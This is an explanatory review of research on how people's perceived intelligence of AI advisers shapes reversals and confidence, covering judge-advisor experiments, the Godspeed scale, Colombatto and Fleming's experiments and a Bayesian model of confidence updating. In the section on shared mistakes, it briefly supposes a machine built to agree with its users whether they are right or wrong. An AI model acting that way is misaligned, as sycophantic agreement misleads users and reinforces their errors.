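# Perceived intelligence of AI systems and overreliance: how confidence follows a machine's agreement

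## How people are tested when a machine gives a second opinion

People can now often get a second opinion on a decision from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In the simplest case, a person picks one of two options without being sure of it, learns that the system disagrees, and then either keeps the first answer or switches. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have run many experiments on what people do after such a disagreement and how sure they feel afterwards. Their responses matter because the person usually makes the final decision. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable system of this kind does harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

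Whether a person should switch to the system's answer depends on the system's actual reliability, which is how often it is right on that task and kind of case. People seldom know this, so they have to rely on their impression of how capable the system is. This impression is called perceived intelligence, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales.

### The two-step procedure

Psychologists had a method for studying second opinions well before the advice came from AI. In a judge-advisor system, an advisor offers an opinion, but only the judge makes the decision. ("System" here means the pair, whether or not it includes a machine.) Researchers usually trace the method to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). For years both parties were human. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel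 and colleagues (2023), covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, about four in five of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, participants answered questions, saw the opinion of one or more anonymous peers and then revised their answers. Later researchers replaced the peer with an algorithm, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge of such studies to around 2020.

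*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a recent example of the procedure. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers (the initial decision) and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction (the final decision) and rated their confidence again.

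Each trial therefore produces two decisions and two confidence ratings, which researchers compare. A reversal is a switch from the initial decision to the other option, and the reversal rate is the share of disagreements in which people switch. The confidence shift is final confidence minus initial confidence. After a reversal, the two ratings refer to different answers, so someone who starts with 60 out of 100 confidence in option A and ends with 60 in option B has a confidence shift of zero despite changing their answer. This makes averages that mix people who switched with people who stayed hard to interpret.

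Where the task is to estimate a number, researchers can measure influence on a finer scale, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a person first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25, because the person moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A choice between two options can't show a partial shift like this. If advice makes a person less sure but doesn't change their choice, only the confidence rating records the effect. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, combined choice and confidence in one slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other. They counted people as having responded to the advice when the mark moved by at least the width of the slider's knob, 3.5% of the scale. Depending on the task,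 between 34% and 54.5% of responses met that threshold.

### What the first answer adds

A simpler design would show people the advice from the start and record one decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this the AI-first workflow and distinguishes it from the human-first workflow, in which people commit to a provisional answer before they see any recommendation. With only one decision recorded, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with the advice was influenced by it or would have chosen the same answer anyway.

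Recording only the decision people make after seeing a system's advice doesn't show how many of them the advice swayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system recommends option B to 100 people and 80 choose it. If 70 would have chosen B anyway, the advice changed the choice of 10 of the other 30, a reversal rate of 33%. If only 40 would have, it changed the choice of 40 of the other 60, a rate of 67%. A control group that decides without advice would show which case is closer to the truth, but only on average. It would not show whose choices changed or how confident people had been beforehand.

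Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same point about overlap between human and machine. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 asked for an initial decision first, and 4 (some of them also among the 20) showed the advice alongside the task. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the requirement into its definition, in which a person's level of reliance is a conditional probability:

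reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation, given that the AI's recommendation ≠ the human's)

When the two recommendations coincide the quantity has no value, since following the system and following oneself come to the same act.

A study of how confidence responds to a machine needs trials in which the machine agrees with the participant as well as trials in which it disagrees. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice in its main experiment only when it contradicted the participant's decision, because none of the ten students in a pre-study had changed a decision after advice that matched it. This design is efficient for counting reversals, but it misses any rise in confidence that agreement produces, and participants learn that advice appears only when it contradicts them.

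The two-step procedure has its own drawback, because asking for an answer first changes how people treat the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. Some saw the tool's output together with the image, while the others had to enter provisional diagnoses before they could reveal the output. Those who answered first agreed less with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the tool contradicted it. They also found the tool less useful, but they did not take longer.

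The sample of nineteen specialists was small, and the difference was minimal for findings that the radiologists considered critical or life-threatening. Fogliato and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment of similar design that detected no difference between the two orders. Still, *From Evidence to Decision* also describes deciding first as a way to reduce reliance on wrong recommendations. Most likely, reversal rates from two-step experiments describe people who have already committed to an answer, and the same advice would influence people at least as much if it were on the screen from the beginning.

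### What the experiments vary

The advice can take many forms. In most of the early AI studies, it was just a label that participants could accept or reject. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adds the system's stated confidence, between 50% and 100%. Jones and colleagues replaced the label with a conversation. Their participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. The experimenters told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so they controlled how often it was right.

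Studies also differ in whether they give outcome feedback, which means telling people after a decision whether it was correct. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants learn after every problem whether they and the system were right, then rate their trust in the system from 0 to 10. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers during the experiment. Jones and colleagues ran the procedure with and without feedback. Feedback lets people track the system's successes and failures. Without it, they can judge the system only against their own sense of the answers, which is unreliable on hard questions.

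Some features of these studies hardly vary. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used lay participants or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), and seven simulated the AI system instead of building one. In the older research on human advice, according to Kämmer and colleagues, participants usually decide within minutes, have no say in whether they receive advice, and have no past or future relationship with the advisor. These conditions are quite different from those of someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year. The procedure isolates the moment of disagreement well, but its results need support from other evidence before anyone applies them to long-term use.

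### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's view. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. A person may also come to trust a system highly because its answers match their own, without assessing its advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do.

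Overreliance is following a system more than its actual reliability warrants, and underreliance is following it less than that. Many studies count each acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance and each rejection of correct advice as underreliance. This is convenient but somewhat rough, because a person who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will sometimes accept wrong advice without being unreasonable.

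### What it means for perceived intelligence to be a moderator

A moderator is a variable that changes how strongly one thing affects another. Here, the question is whether perceived intelligence changes how strongly disagreement affects reversals. The table uses invented numbers to show what moderation would look like.

| Group | Reversals after agreement | Reversals after disagreement | Effect of disagreement |
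|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the system's intelligence low | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| Rates the system's intelligence high | 2% | 70% | 68 points |

Almost nobody in either group changes an answer that the system has just agreed with. The groups differ only when the system disagrees, and the effect of disagreement is 30 percentage points larger among people who think the system is intelligent. If the second group had instead changed 12% of its answers after agreement and 50% after disagreement, it would have changed its answers more often than the first group in both cases. But disagreement would have added the same 38 points in each group, so perceived intelligence would not have moderated its effect as measured in percentage points.

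Statisticians test for this pattern with an interaction term, the product of the two variables. For reversals, a common model is

log-odds of reversal = b₀ + b₁D + b₂R + b₃(D × R)

where D is 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement, R is 1 for a high rating and 0 for a low one, and the odds are the chance of a reversal divided by the chance of none. The coefficient b₃ carries the moderation. In the invented table, disagreement multiplies the odds of a reversal by about 33 in the first group and by about 114 in the second. The second multiplier is 3.5 times the first, and b₃ is the natural logarithm of 3.5, about 1.25. In real data R is normally a person's score on a scale and not a division into two groups, but the logic is the same. Percentage points and odds can give different verdicts when the rates after agreement differ between groups, so it is worth knowing which of them an analysis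 uses.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found an interaction of this kind with robots that gave random advice in a simulated drone-strike task. An interaction does not show that the high rating caused the extra reversals, because people who rate a machine highly may also think less of their own judgement, and that alone could make them more likely to reverse their decisions.

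### From agreement to overreliance

People tend to become more confident in a choice when an AI system agrees with it and less confident when the system disagrees. The more intelligent they think the system is, the more their confidence shifts. Both tendencies are sensible if people judge the system's intelligence accurately, since a better advisor deserves more weight, but perceived intelligence can differ from actual reliability.

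Vodrahalli and colleagues gave two groups identical advice, labelled as coming from an AI system for one group and from people for the other. On three tasks (dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes), most participants expected AI to do better than the average person, and the AI label led more of them to change their answers. On a fourth task, spotting sarcasm, 80% expected people to do better, and the human label had more influence. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants judged robots to be more confident than other people (average ratings of 54 and 46), although the two performed identically. Experience does not reliably correct these beliefs. When Jones and colleagues withheld outcome feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong in every earlier conversation still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with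 38% for one that had always been right.

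## What perceived intelligence is and what raises it

Perceived intelligence is a person's impression of how capable a system is, so two people can judge the same chatbot very differently, and one person's judgement can change quickly while the chatbot stays the same. The impression is also general, because someone who calls a system intelligent usually means that it would do well at many things, including some they have never seen it do.

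Researchers define perceived intelligence differently. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI translation, uses a broad definition, in which a system seems intelligent to the extent that it appears efficient, useful, goal-directed, autonomous, and able to process language and produce effective output. This is much broader than the everyday meaning of the word. A spam filter, for example, is useful and works unsupervised, but few people would call it intelligent. Other researchers restrict the term to capacities such as reasoning and planning. It therefore helps to look at the questions that participants answer.

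### The Godspeed questionnaire

A popular set of questions comes from robotics. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, reviewed earlier measures and turned them into five short questionnaires with a common format. They named the series Godspeed because they wanted to help robot builders on their way. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists 24 items in all, five of them for perceived intelligence:

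- incompetent / competent
- ignorant / knowledgeable
- irresponsible / responsible
- unintelligent / intelligent
- foolish / sensible

The two words in each pair are the ends of a scale from 1 to 5, and participants pick the number that fits their impression of the robot. Psychologists call this format a semantic differential. The score is the mean of the five answers, so someone who answers 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 gives the robot a 4.0.

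The items come from a seven-point scale that Warner and Sugarman published in 1996, in research on how people judge one another from appearance, speech and handwriting. This probably explains why the list includes "responsible", a word that suits a person or a household robot better than a translation program.

A questionnaire of this kind is useful only if its items measure the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items of similar spread with an average correlation of *r* between them is

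alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Bartneck and colleagues report Cronbach's alphas of 0.75, 0.763 and 0.769 from three studies, above the usual minimum of 0.7. With five items, an alpha of 0.76 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.39 between items. People who find a robot more competent also tend to find it more sensible, but the two ratings often differ.

Alpha can't show whether the items measure perceived intelligence or something else, such as how much people like the robot. Factor analysis can help, because it groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020) describes an earlier analysis with 215 participants in which the intelligence and likeability items mostly fell into separate groups. The items for humanlikeness and for seeming alive separated less well, so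 the intelligence items are among the sounder parts of the questionnaire.

Godspeed scores are not interchangeable with similar measures. Scheunemann's team had 36 people interact with a small rolling robot that behaved in three slightly different ways, then asked which version they would choose to meet again. Warmth and competence ratings from another questionnaire predicted the choice better than any Godspeed score, including perceived intelligence.

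Bartneck's team also warn against reading the scores as absolute values. The scores are for comparing one robot with another, and a 4.0 does not mean that a system is intelligent or that it is right 80% of the time. The team expected people's standards to change as robots became familiar, so a 4 given in 2009 may reflect quite a different opinion from a 4 given in 2026. People also differ in how generously they rate things in general, so two ratings by the same person are easier to compare than ratings by two people.

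### Intelligence and experience

Another approach is to ask which mental capacities people think a system has. In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people rate the mental capacities of 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind*, 2007). The ratings fell along two dimensions, "experience" and "agency". Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain, pride and joy. Agency is the capacity for self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*).

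Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, make a similar distinction for the systems behind chatbots. They count reasoning and planning as intelligence, and emotions and consciousness as experience. Their "intelligence" is narrower than the 2007 category of "agency", which also includes morality and self-control.

Researchers need to ask about perceived intelligence and perceived consciousness separately because different cues affect them. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites research in which people credited chatbots with more conscious feeling when the text had an emotional tone, referred to the chatbot's own past or contained phrases such as "I might be wrong". Admitting possible error may well make an answer seem less reliable while making the chatbot seem more conscious. A researcher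 who asked only how much of a "mind" the system had would mix up the two effects.

### Competence, humanlikeness and confidence

Task competence is ability at one particular task, such as translation. Mao and colleagues distinguish the quality people see in a given translation from the broader capabilities they infer from it. That inference can be wrong because a sample of translations contains little information about the system's other abilities.

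Humanlikeness has its own Godspeed scale, with pairs such as machinelike/humanlike and unconscious/conscious, but researchers do not always separate it from intelligence. Mao's team treat a system's apparent ability to understand, anticipate and plan as a form of humanlikeness, whereas Colombatto, Birch and Fleming count planning as intelligence. When a study finds that people trust "humanlike" systems more, part of the effect may therefore be due to perceived intelligence, depending on which questions participants were asked.

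Perceived confidence is how sure of its answer people think a system is. A forecaster who gives a 55% chance of rain is unsure about tomorrow but may still be excellent. Observers can also think an adviser is very confident while knowing that the adviser is wrong. Still, people tend to think that agents who seem more confident have done better. In the first four experiments of *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, the correlation between how confident an agent seemed and how well people thought it had done ranged from 0.26 to 0.44. Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings shared between 7% and 19% of their variation.

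### Reports and counting

Perceived intelligence also differs in form from actual reliability. A person can sum up a system in one impression, but the system has a separate reliability for every task and kind of case. Take an imaginary system that is excellent at long reports and poor at counting. Say that 95% of the claims in its reports are correct, and that it gives the right total for only 40% of the lists it counts. No single figure describes how often it is right overall, because that depends on what people ask:

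overall reliability = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.40

Here *w* is the share of requests that concern reports. A person who asks about reports nine times in ten would see the system succeed 89.5% of the time, while someone who asks about them half the time would see it succeed 67.5% of the time. Both could judge their own experience accurately and still disagree about how good the system is.

The first person's impression would also be a poor guide to how well the system counts. If they relied on its totals because of its overall record, they would expect about 90% of them to be right, when only 40% are. More experience with the same mix of requests would only make them surer of the 89.5% figure. They would need to keep a separate record for each task, which few people do deliberately.

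The example also shows why asking whether perceived intelligence is "accurate" can be misleading. A person could reasonably rate this system highly as a summary of its reports. The rating becomes a problem when they use it to decide whether to believe a total.

### Seven experiments on the confidence people read into machines

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming ran seven experiments to test whether people judge a machine differently from a person when the two perform identically. They published the experiments in April 2026, but registered their plans for the first five between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. The last two date from 2024. Each experiment had 52 to 113 participants after exclusions, all recruited online.

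In the basic version, participants first did a visual task. They saw two squares of random black and white dots and chose the one that also contained a faint striped pattern. The software adjusted the pattern until they were right roughly 60% to 75% of the time. They then watched two agents do the same task, one described as another participant and the other as a robot. After each choice, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how confident they thought the agent had been. The same rules generated both agents' choices and response times.

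In Experiment 2, those rules came from a small neural network, so both agents behaved like machines and answered in about a quarter of a second. The 109 participants gave the robot an average confidence rating of 64.15 and the person 52.08. This 12-point gap was larger than the effect of being right, which raised ratings by only about 9 points. Participants also thought the robot had done better at the task and said they would trust it more.

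A quarter of a second is suspiciously quick for a person, so some participants may have doubted that they were watching a human. The other experiments suggest that this doubt probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Experiment 1 took its response times from real people and still found a gap. Experiment 3 removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm", so only the label differed. Experiment 4 replaced the visual task with a quiz about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and showed answers that real people had given.

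| Experiment | Task | Confidence credited to the machine | Confidence credited to the person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faint pattern, human-like behaviour | 54.18 | 45.65 | 8.53 |
| 2 | Faint pattern, machine-like behaviour | 64.15 | 52.08 | 12.07 |
| 3 | Faint pattern, label only | 56.83 | 48.04 | 8.79 |
| 4 | Country populations | 63.15 | 59.12 | 4.03 |
| 6 | Emotions in faces | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

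The gap was widest when participants began watching the robot, especially if they had watched the person first. It narrowed as they saw more choices but did not disappear. Participants evidently learned from what they saw, but 88 trials with each agent did not overcome their initial expectations.

The effect had a limit in Experiment 6. Participants watched agents decide which of six emotions a face showed, and overall they rated the machine and the person about equally confident. But each group gave higher ratings to the agent it watched second. Those who watched the machine first rated its confidence at 68.86 and the person's at 73.19, while those who watched the person first rated the person's at 67.42 and the machine's at 71.00. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that the machine benefited when people had just seen another human make odd choices. A simpler explanation may be that participants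 became more generous as the session went on, since ratings also rose within each block of trials.

Experiment 5 examined behaviour by having 52 participants do the visual task in the two-step procedure, with either a person or an algorithm as the adviser. The adviser disagreed with them on 36% of trials, and they changed their answer on about 30% of those. They switched more often for the algorithm than for the person, although the two advisers were equally accurate. They were also more likely to switch when their first choice had been wrong, so they were not following advice blindly.

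This result fits the idea that people defer to machines because machines seem confident, but the experiment did not test that idea because participants did not rate either adviser's confidence. Participants did rate an adviser's performance higher when they took its advice more often (a correlation of 0.48). But each participant contributed two points to that correlation, one for the person and one for the algorithm, so a correlation would appear even if the algorithm scored higher on the two measures for separate reasons.

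Experiment 7 comes closest to showing a cause. Participants watched two algorithms make 44 choices each and learned after every choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase, the feedback stopped and both algorithms were right 65% of the time. Participants still had more confidence in the previously better algorithm, 58.88 against 55.13, and rated it as more competent and trustworthy. Since both agents were algorithms and now performed equally well, the difference must have come from what participants had seen earlier.

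The effect was modest. A difference of 25 percentage points in observed accuracy changed perceived confidence by 3.75 points, even after the researchers excluded 17 people who failed checks on whether they were following the algorithms' successes and failures. The labels in the first three experiments had a larger effect. Either most people already hold beliefs about computers that outweigh what they could learn in 44 trials, or something besides expected accuracy makes machines seem confident. Colombatto and Fleming think both may be true. They point out that people presumably expected humans to be better than computers at reading faces, yet overall did not judge them to be more confident.

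Participants had some reason to keep trusting the algorithm, because it had been right 79% of the time in the first phase and nobody told them that its accuracy had changed. A good record improves people's impression of a system, and they keep that impression in situations where the record no longer applies.

### What else raises the appraisal

Of the things that raise perceived intelligence, good performance has the best evidence. Besides Experiment 7, Mao's team cite an experiment in which more reliable drivers' assistants seemed more intelligent, and an older one in which people judged a poker-playing program more by its play than by the face on the screen. In 2009, Bartneck's team expected a robot's perceived intelligence to depend ultimately on its competence. They said people can see intelligent patterns in a robot's more or less random behaviour, but thought this illusion would last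 only for short interactions, which are what most experiments on advice use.

Evidence that fluency raises perceived intelligence is mixed. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites research in which people took fluent text as a sign that a language model understood its subject, even when its performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. Mao's team showed 306 people translations next to the original text. Some translations were AI-generated and easy to read, while others were versions that the researchers had revised to stay closer to the original. People rated the system behind the closer versions as more intelligent when the texts were simple stories, but their ratings did not reliably differ for difficult literary and philosophical prose.

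So extra readability did not make the system seem more intelligent in either case. The experiment does not rule out an effect of fluency, because even the less readable versions may have been fluent enough for readers. Mao's team cite earlier work in which clumsy machine translations put people off strongly, while smooth but inaccurate ones bothered them much less. Poor language probably lowers perceived intelligence more than polish raises it. Nearly all modern systems write well, so fluency is now a poor way to tell good ones from bad ones. The result for difficult prose is also worrying, because people had the original in front of them and still did not give a higher rating to the version that preserved more of it.

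Responsive speech may also raise perceived intelligence, but there is less evidence for this. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people most consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to machines that use language and react to what a person says or does. This is related to perceived intelligence, but someone can think that a chatbot has goals without thinking that it is good at anything. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, people attributed more confidence to faster choices. That makes sense for a human who hesitates over hard questions, but a chatbot's response time depends partly on its hardware and on how many other people are using it, which have nothing to do with the answer.

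Research on humanlike design is extensive, and its results are mixed. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested different versions of a financial advice system on 1,256 people. Humanlikeness increased both affective trust, which rests on warmth, and cognitive trust, which includes judgements of competence and is therefore close to perceived intelligence. The increase in cognitive trust made the advice seem less risky to people who knew little about finance and more risky to those who knew a lot.

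What people report may also differ from what they do. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of humanlike agents and trust, and found that most used still images or hypothetical scenarios and asked people how they felt. The review describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp that also measured behaviour. People said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

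### From one task to another

Success at one task can also raise expectations of another. People judge each other this way all the time. Someone who can write a sound report on a company's finances can almost certainly count the names on a list, because people rarely have the first skill without the second. For an AI system, the inference is only as reliable as the link between the two skills in that system, and a user has no particular reason to know how strong that link is.

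The experiments so far only indirectly test whether people generalise from one task to another. Experiment 7 shows that people's impression of a system persists after its performance changes, but the task stayed the same throughout. A direct test would keep that experiment's first phase and change the second. Participants would watch one system write good reports and another write bad ones, then estimate how well each would count. If the systems counted equally well, any difference in the estimates would measure how far people generalise from report writing to counting.

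Some evidence suggests that people do not generalise their confidence in machines to every task. Colombatto and Fleming's participants attributed extra confidence to machines in spotting patterns and comparing populations, but not overall in reading emotions. Vodrahalli's participants made a similar exception for sarcasm. People seem to have a rough idea of which tasks suit a computer. If so, they should be most likely to overrate a system on tasks that it does badly but that look like ordinary computer work. Counting is a good example, since people have used machines that never miscount for decades, and a system that writes impressive reports gives them another reason not to check the total.

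## How confidence moves when a machine agrees or disagrees

A better adviser's opinion deserves more weight. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much more by giving the confidence an ideal reasoner would have after a second opinion. Researchers can compare real people's confidence with that standard.

### The rule for an ideal reasoner

The rule uses *p*, the probability the person gives that their initial decision is right, and *q*, how often they believe the machine is right on cases of this kind. In its simplest form, the rule assumes two options and independent errors, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong.

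Take *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.80, and imagine 100 decisions like this. The person is right in 60 of them, and the machine agrees in 48 of those 60. The person is wrong in the other 40, and the machine makes the same mistake in 8. So the two agree 56 times, and the person is right in 48 of those cases, or 85.7%. They disagree 44 times, and the person is right in only 12, or 27.3%. In general, confidence in the initial decision should become:

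after agreement: pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

after disagreement: p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

Since there are only two options, a confidence of 0.273 in the first answer means a confidence of 0.727 in the other, so an ideal reasoner would switch. If *q* were 0.50, the machine would be no better than a coin toss, both formulas would give 0.60, and confidence would not change.

After a disagreement, a person should switch to the machine's answer whenever *q* exceeds *p*. The ideal reasoner in the example therefore always ends up with the machine's answer and is right 80% of the time. The initial decision affects only the reasoner's confidence, which should be 85.7% when the machine agrees and 72.7% when it disagrees.

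The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A confidence of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and an accuracy of 0.80 means odds of 4. Agreement multiplies the first number by the second, which gives 6, and disagreement divides it, which gives 0.375. Logarithms turn this into addition and subtraction:

log-odds of the initial decision afterwards = log-odds of p ± log-odds of q

Agreement moves the person's confidence up, measured in log-odds, and disagreement moves it down by the same amount. The size of this step depends only on *q*, how often the person believes the machine is right. The step is 1.39 when *q* is 80%, 0.85 when it is 70% and zero when it is 50%. The formula therefore makes believed accuracy a moderator of how much agreement or disagreement changes confidence.

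Perceived intelligence matters here only through its effect on *q*. The decision to switch also depends on *p*, so two people with the same opinion of a machine can reasonably respond to it differently if one knows the subject better.

### What higher believed accuracy should do

The table shows the rule's results for an unsure person and a confident one.

| Believed accuracy | Starts at 0.60, machine agrees | Starts at 0.60, machine disagrees | Starts at 0.90, machine agrees | Starts at 0.90, machine disagrees |
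|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | stays at 0.600 | 0.900 | stays at 0.900 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | undecided at 0.500 | 0.931 | stays at 0.857 |
| 0.70 | 0.778 | switches at 0.609 | 0.955 | stays at 0.794 |
| 0.80 | 0.857 | switches at 0.727 | 0.973 | stays at 0.692 |
| 0.90 | 0.931 | switches at 0.857 | 0.988 | undecided at 0.500 |

The more accurate people believe a machine is, the more confidence they should gain when it agrees with them, the more they should lose when it disagrees and they keep their answer, and the more confident they should be in the new answer when they switch. An experiment can test these three predictions if it records confidence as well as choices and asks people how intelligent they find the machine, as the drone-strike simulations did.

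The third prediction is that confidence after a switch can be higher or lower than before, depending on how good the person thinks the machine is (*q*). Someone who starts at 0.60 should become more confident after switching only if *q* is above about 0.69. For someone who starts at 0.80, *q* would have to be above about 0.94.

Under this rule, agreement and disagreement move confidence equally far in log-odds, but disagreement should move it further in percentage points, which matters when interpreting experiments. Someone who starts at 0.90 and puts the machine's accuracy at 0.80 should gain 7 points from agreement and lose 21 from disagreement, because there is less room above 0.90 than below it.

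### Shared mistakes

People and machines often make the same mistakes, because what makes a case hard for one can make it hard for the other. Agreement is then weaker evidence. If *x* is the share of all cases in which both are wrong, confidence after agreement should be

(p + q − 1 + x) / (p + q − 1 + 2x)

In the example, independent errors make *x* 0.08, which gives the same 0.857 as before. Suppose *x* is 0.16 instead, with the person still right 60% of the time and the machine 80%. They now agree in 72 cases out of 100, and the person is right in 56 of those, or 77.8%. The gain from agreement falls from 26 points to 18. Disagreement becomes stronger evidence, because the machine is right in 24 of the 28 cases where they differ. Someone who overlooks shared errors will give too much weight to agreement and too little to disagreement. A machine built to agree with its users is a more extreme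 case, since it would agree whether they were right or wrong.

Real data show this overlap. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition of their last experiment, 86 participants decided first and saw an AI system's prediction only if it contradicted them. The system was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants' first decisions were wrong for 11% of the pairs that the system got right, and for 26% of those it got wrong. These shares imply that about 2.3% of the answers on which participant and system agreed were wrong, twice the roughly 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, as the simple rule assumes. Both figures are small because the participants and the system were good at the task.

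The overlap between people's mistakes and a machine's can also vary widely from case to case. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) gave 50 people without medical training 15 images of skin lesions, three of which their AI system misclassified. On two of the three, most participants initially gave the right answer. On the third, 88% made the same mistake as the system, so its agreement could only strengthen their error. Pathologists are open to the same problem. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which an AI system repeated pathologists' own flawed estimates of how much of a sample was tumour, which reinforced those estimates. The researchers called this "false confirmation".

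Shared errors matter even more when several machines give advice. If the machines' errors were independent, each agreement would justify more confidence. A person who is 60% confident should rise to 95% after three machines agree, if each is right 70% of the time, and to 99% after five. A machine that disagrees would cancel out one that agrees, so two agreements and one disagreement should raise the person's confidence only to 78%, the same as a single agreement.

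*More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three or five AI advisors on 348 people. People were more accurate with three advisors than with one, but five brought no further benefit. When the advisors nearly all agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissent reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

Every advisor was right in exactly 70% of the test cases. All were decision trees (simple models that classify by a series of yes-or-no questions) from a single random forest, trained on the same 500 cases. The researchers chose trees that varied in their predictions, but trees grown from the same data tend to share some errors. If advisors this accurate were independent, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three advisors and 84% with five, so five should have helped. Shared errors may explain why they didn't, although people may also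 struggle to take in five explanations. Participants had little way to tell whether the opinions of a unanimous panel were independent. People have the same problem when they ask a question of several commercial chatbots trained on much of the same text.

### Confidence after agreement, holding out and switching

The self-diagnosis study by Röthlingshöfer's team measured confidence in all three situations. The 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommendation and answered again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that the "AI" agreed with each participant in four cases and contradicted them in the other four, whatever they had chosen.

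Agreement between a person and a machine is stronger evidence with three options than with two, because if both are wrong, they may choose different wrong answers. If the wrong options are equally tempting, agreement should raise confidence from 0.60 to 0.92 when *q* is 0.80. A machine that is right half the time also becomes useful, since guessing would succeed only a third of the time. The person should still switch to the machine's answer only if *q* exceeds *p*.

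When the AI agreed with participants, their average confidence rose by 0.96 points, from 4.46 to 5.42, and they changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of trials. When the AI disagreed, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials, and their average confidence fell by only 0.09 points. That average combines a fall of 0.36 in the 176 trials where participants kept their diagnosis with a rise of 0.24 in the 148 where they switched. After a switch, the confidence rating referred to the new diagnosis.

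Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence rose by 14 points after agreement, fell by 2 when participants switched to the machine's answer, and fell further when they kept their own. In both studies, agreement increased confidence and keeping one's own answer despite disagreement reduced it, as the rule predicts. People who switched ended up about as sure of the machine's answer as they had been of their own. The rule allows this, but it would be a coincidence if *q* had just the right value in two such different studies. People may instead carry their general sense of certainty over to the new answer without working out how sure of it they should be.

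Röthlingshöfer's team expected a humanlike voice to influence people more than a flat, synthetic one. Participants rated the humanlike voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy, but the AI influenced them about equally with either voice. They also rated the two voices as equally competent, on an item from the Godspeed scale for perceived intelligence. This fits the rule that warmth matters only if it changes how accurate people think the machine is. The evidence is limited because even the warmer voice sounded fairly artificial, and the estimate of how voice affected switching was very imprecise.

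### Confirmation bias and the selection of holdouts

Confidence rose by 0.96 after agreement and fell by 0.09 after contradiction. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute this gap to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after agreement. The gap remained when they repeated the analysis using only the trials in which participants kept their first choice.

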